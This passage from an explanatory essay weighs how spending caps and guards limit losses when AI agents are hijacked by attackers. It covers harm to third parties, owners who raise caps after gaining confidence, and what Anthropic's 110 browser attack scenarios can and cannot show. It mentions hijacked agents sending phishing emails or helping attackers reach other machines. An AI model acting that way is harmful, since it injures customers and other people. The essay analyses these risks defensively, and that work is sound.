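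The model includes only the owner's losses. With the $200 cap, the cheapest choice leaves about seven compromises instead of 1.4, and a hijacked agent can still send phishing emails to customers or help an attacker reach other computers. The owner saves money while other people bear some of the harm, so a regulator or an insurer might reasonably require more guarding than the owner would choose.

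### Trusting a capped agent with more

Owners who feel protected by a limit may give the agent more to do. OpenAI's guide says that teams can consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits are effective. This is sensible if they recalculate the risk, but the reduction in losses can disappear quickly. Suppose the owner with the $200 cap, pleased to have lost only $2,000, raises the cap to $1,000 and runs five times as many agents. If attackers now make 5,000 attempts and 1% succeed, the owner loses $50,000, as much as before it had a cap.

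That could still be a good decision, because the owner also gets the work of five times as many agents. But it would be a mistake to assume that the agents are as safe as before just because each one still has a limit.

Research on drivers gives some idea of how strong this effect might be. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled the equipment's benefit. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belts reduced traffic deaths overall, with no significant evidence that drivers who wore them took more risks. Owners of agents may behave differently from drivers, because they often adopt limits so that they can delegate more.

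Guards can produce false confidence too. No attack succeeded in Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios with all safeguards on. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an owner might face, that result would be consistent with a success rate as high as 2.7%. The real rate could be higher, because the sample wasn't random and Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model.

Limits at least make overconfidence easier to detect, because an owner can add up what it has authorised. A business with 400 agents, each capped at $50 a day, can see that it has $20,000 a day at stake, and it can require approval for any change that raises the total. It has no similar way to calculate how far its guards have fallen behind new attacks.
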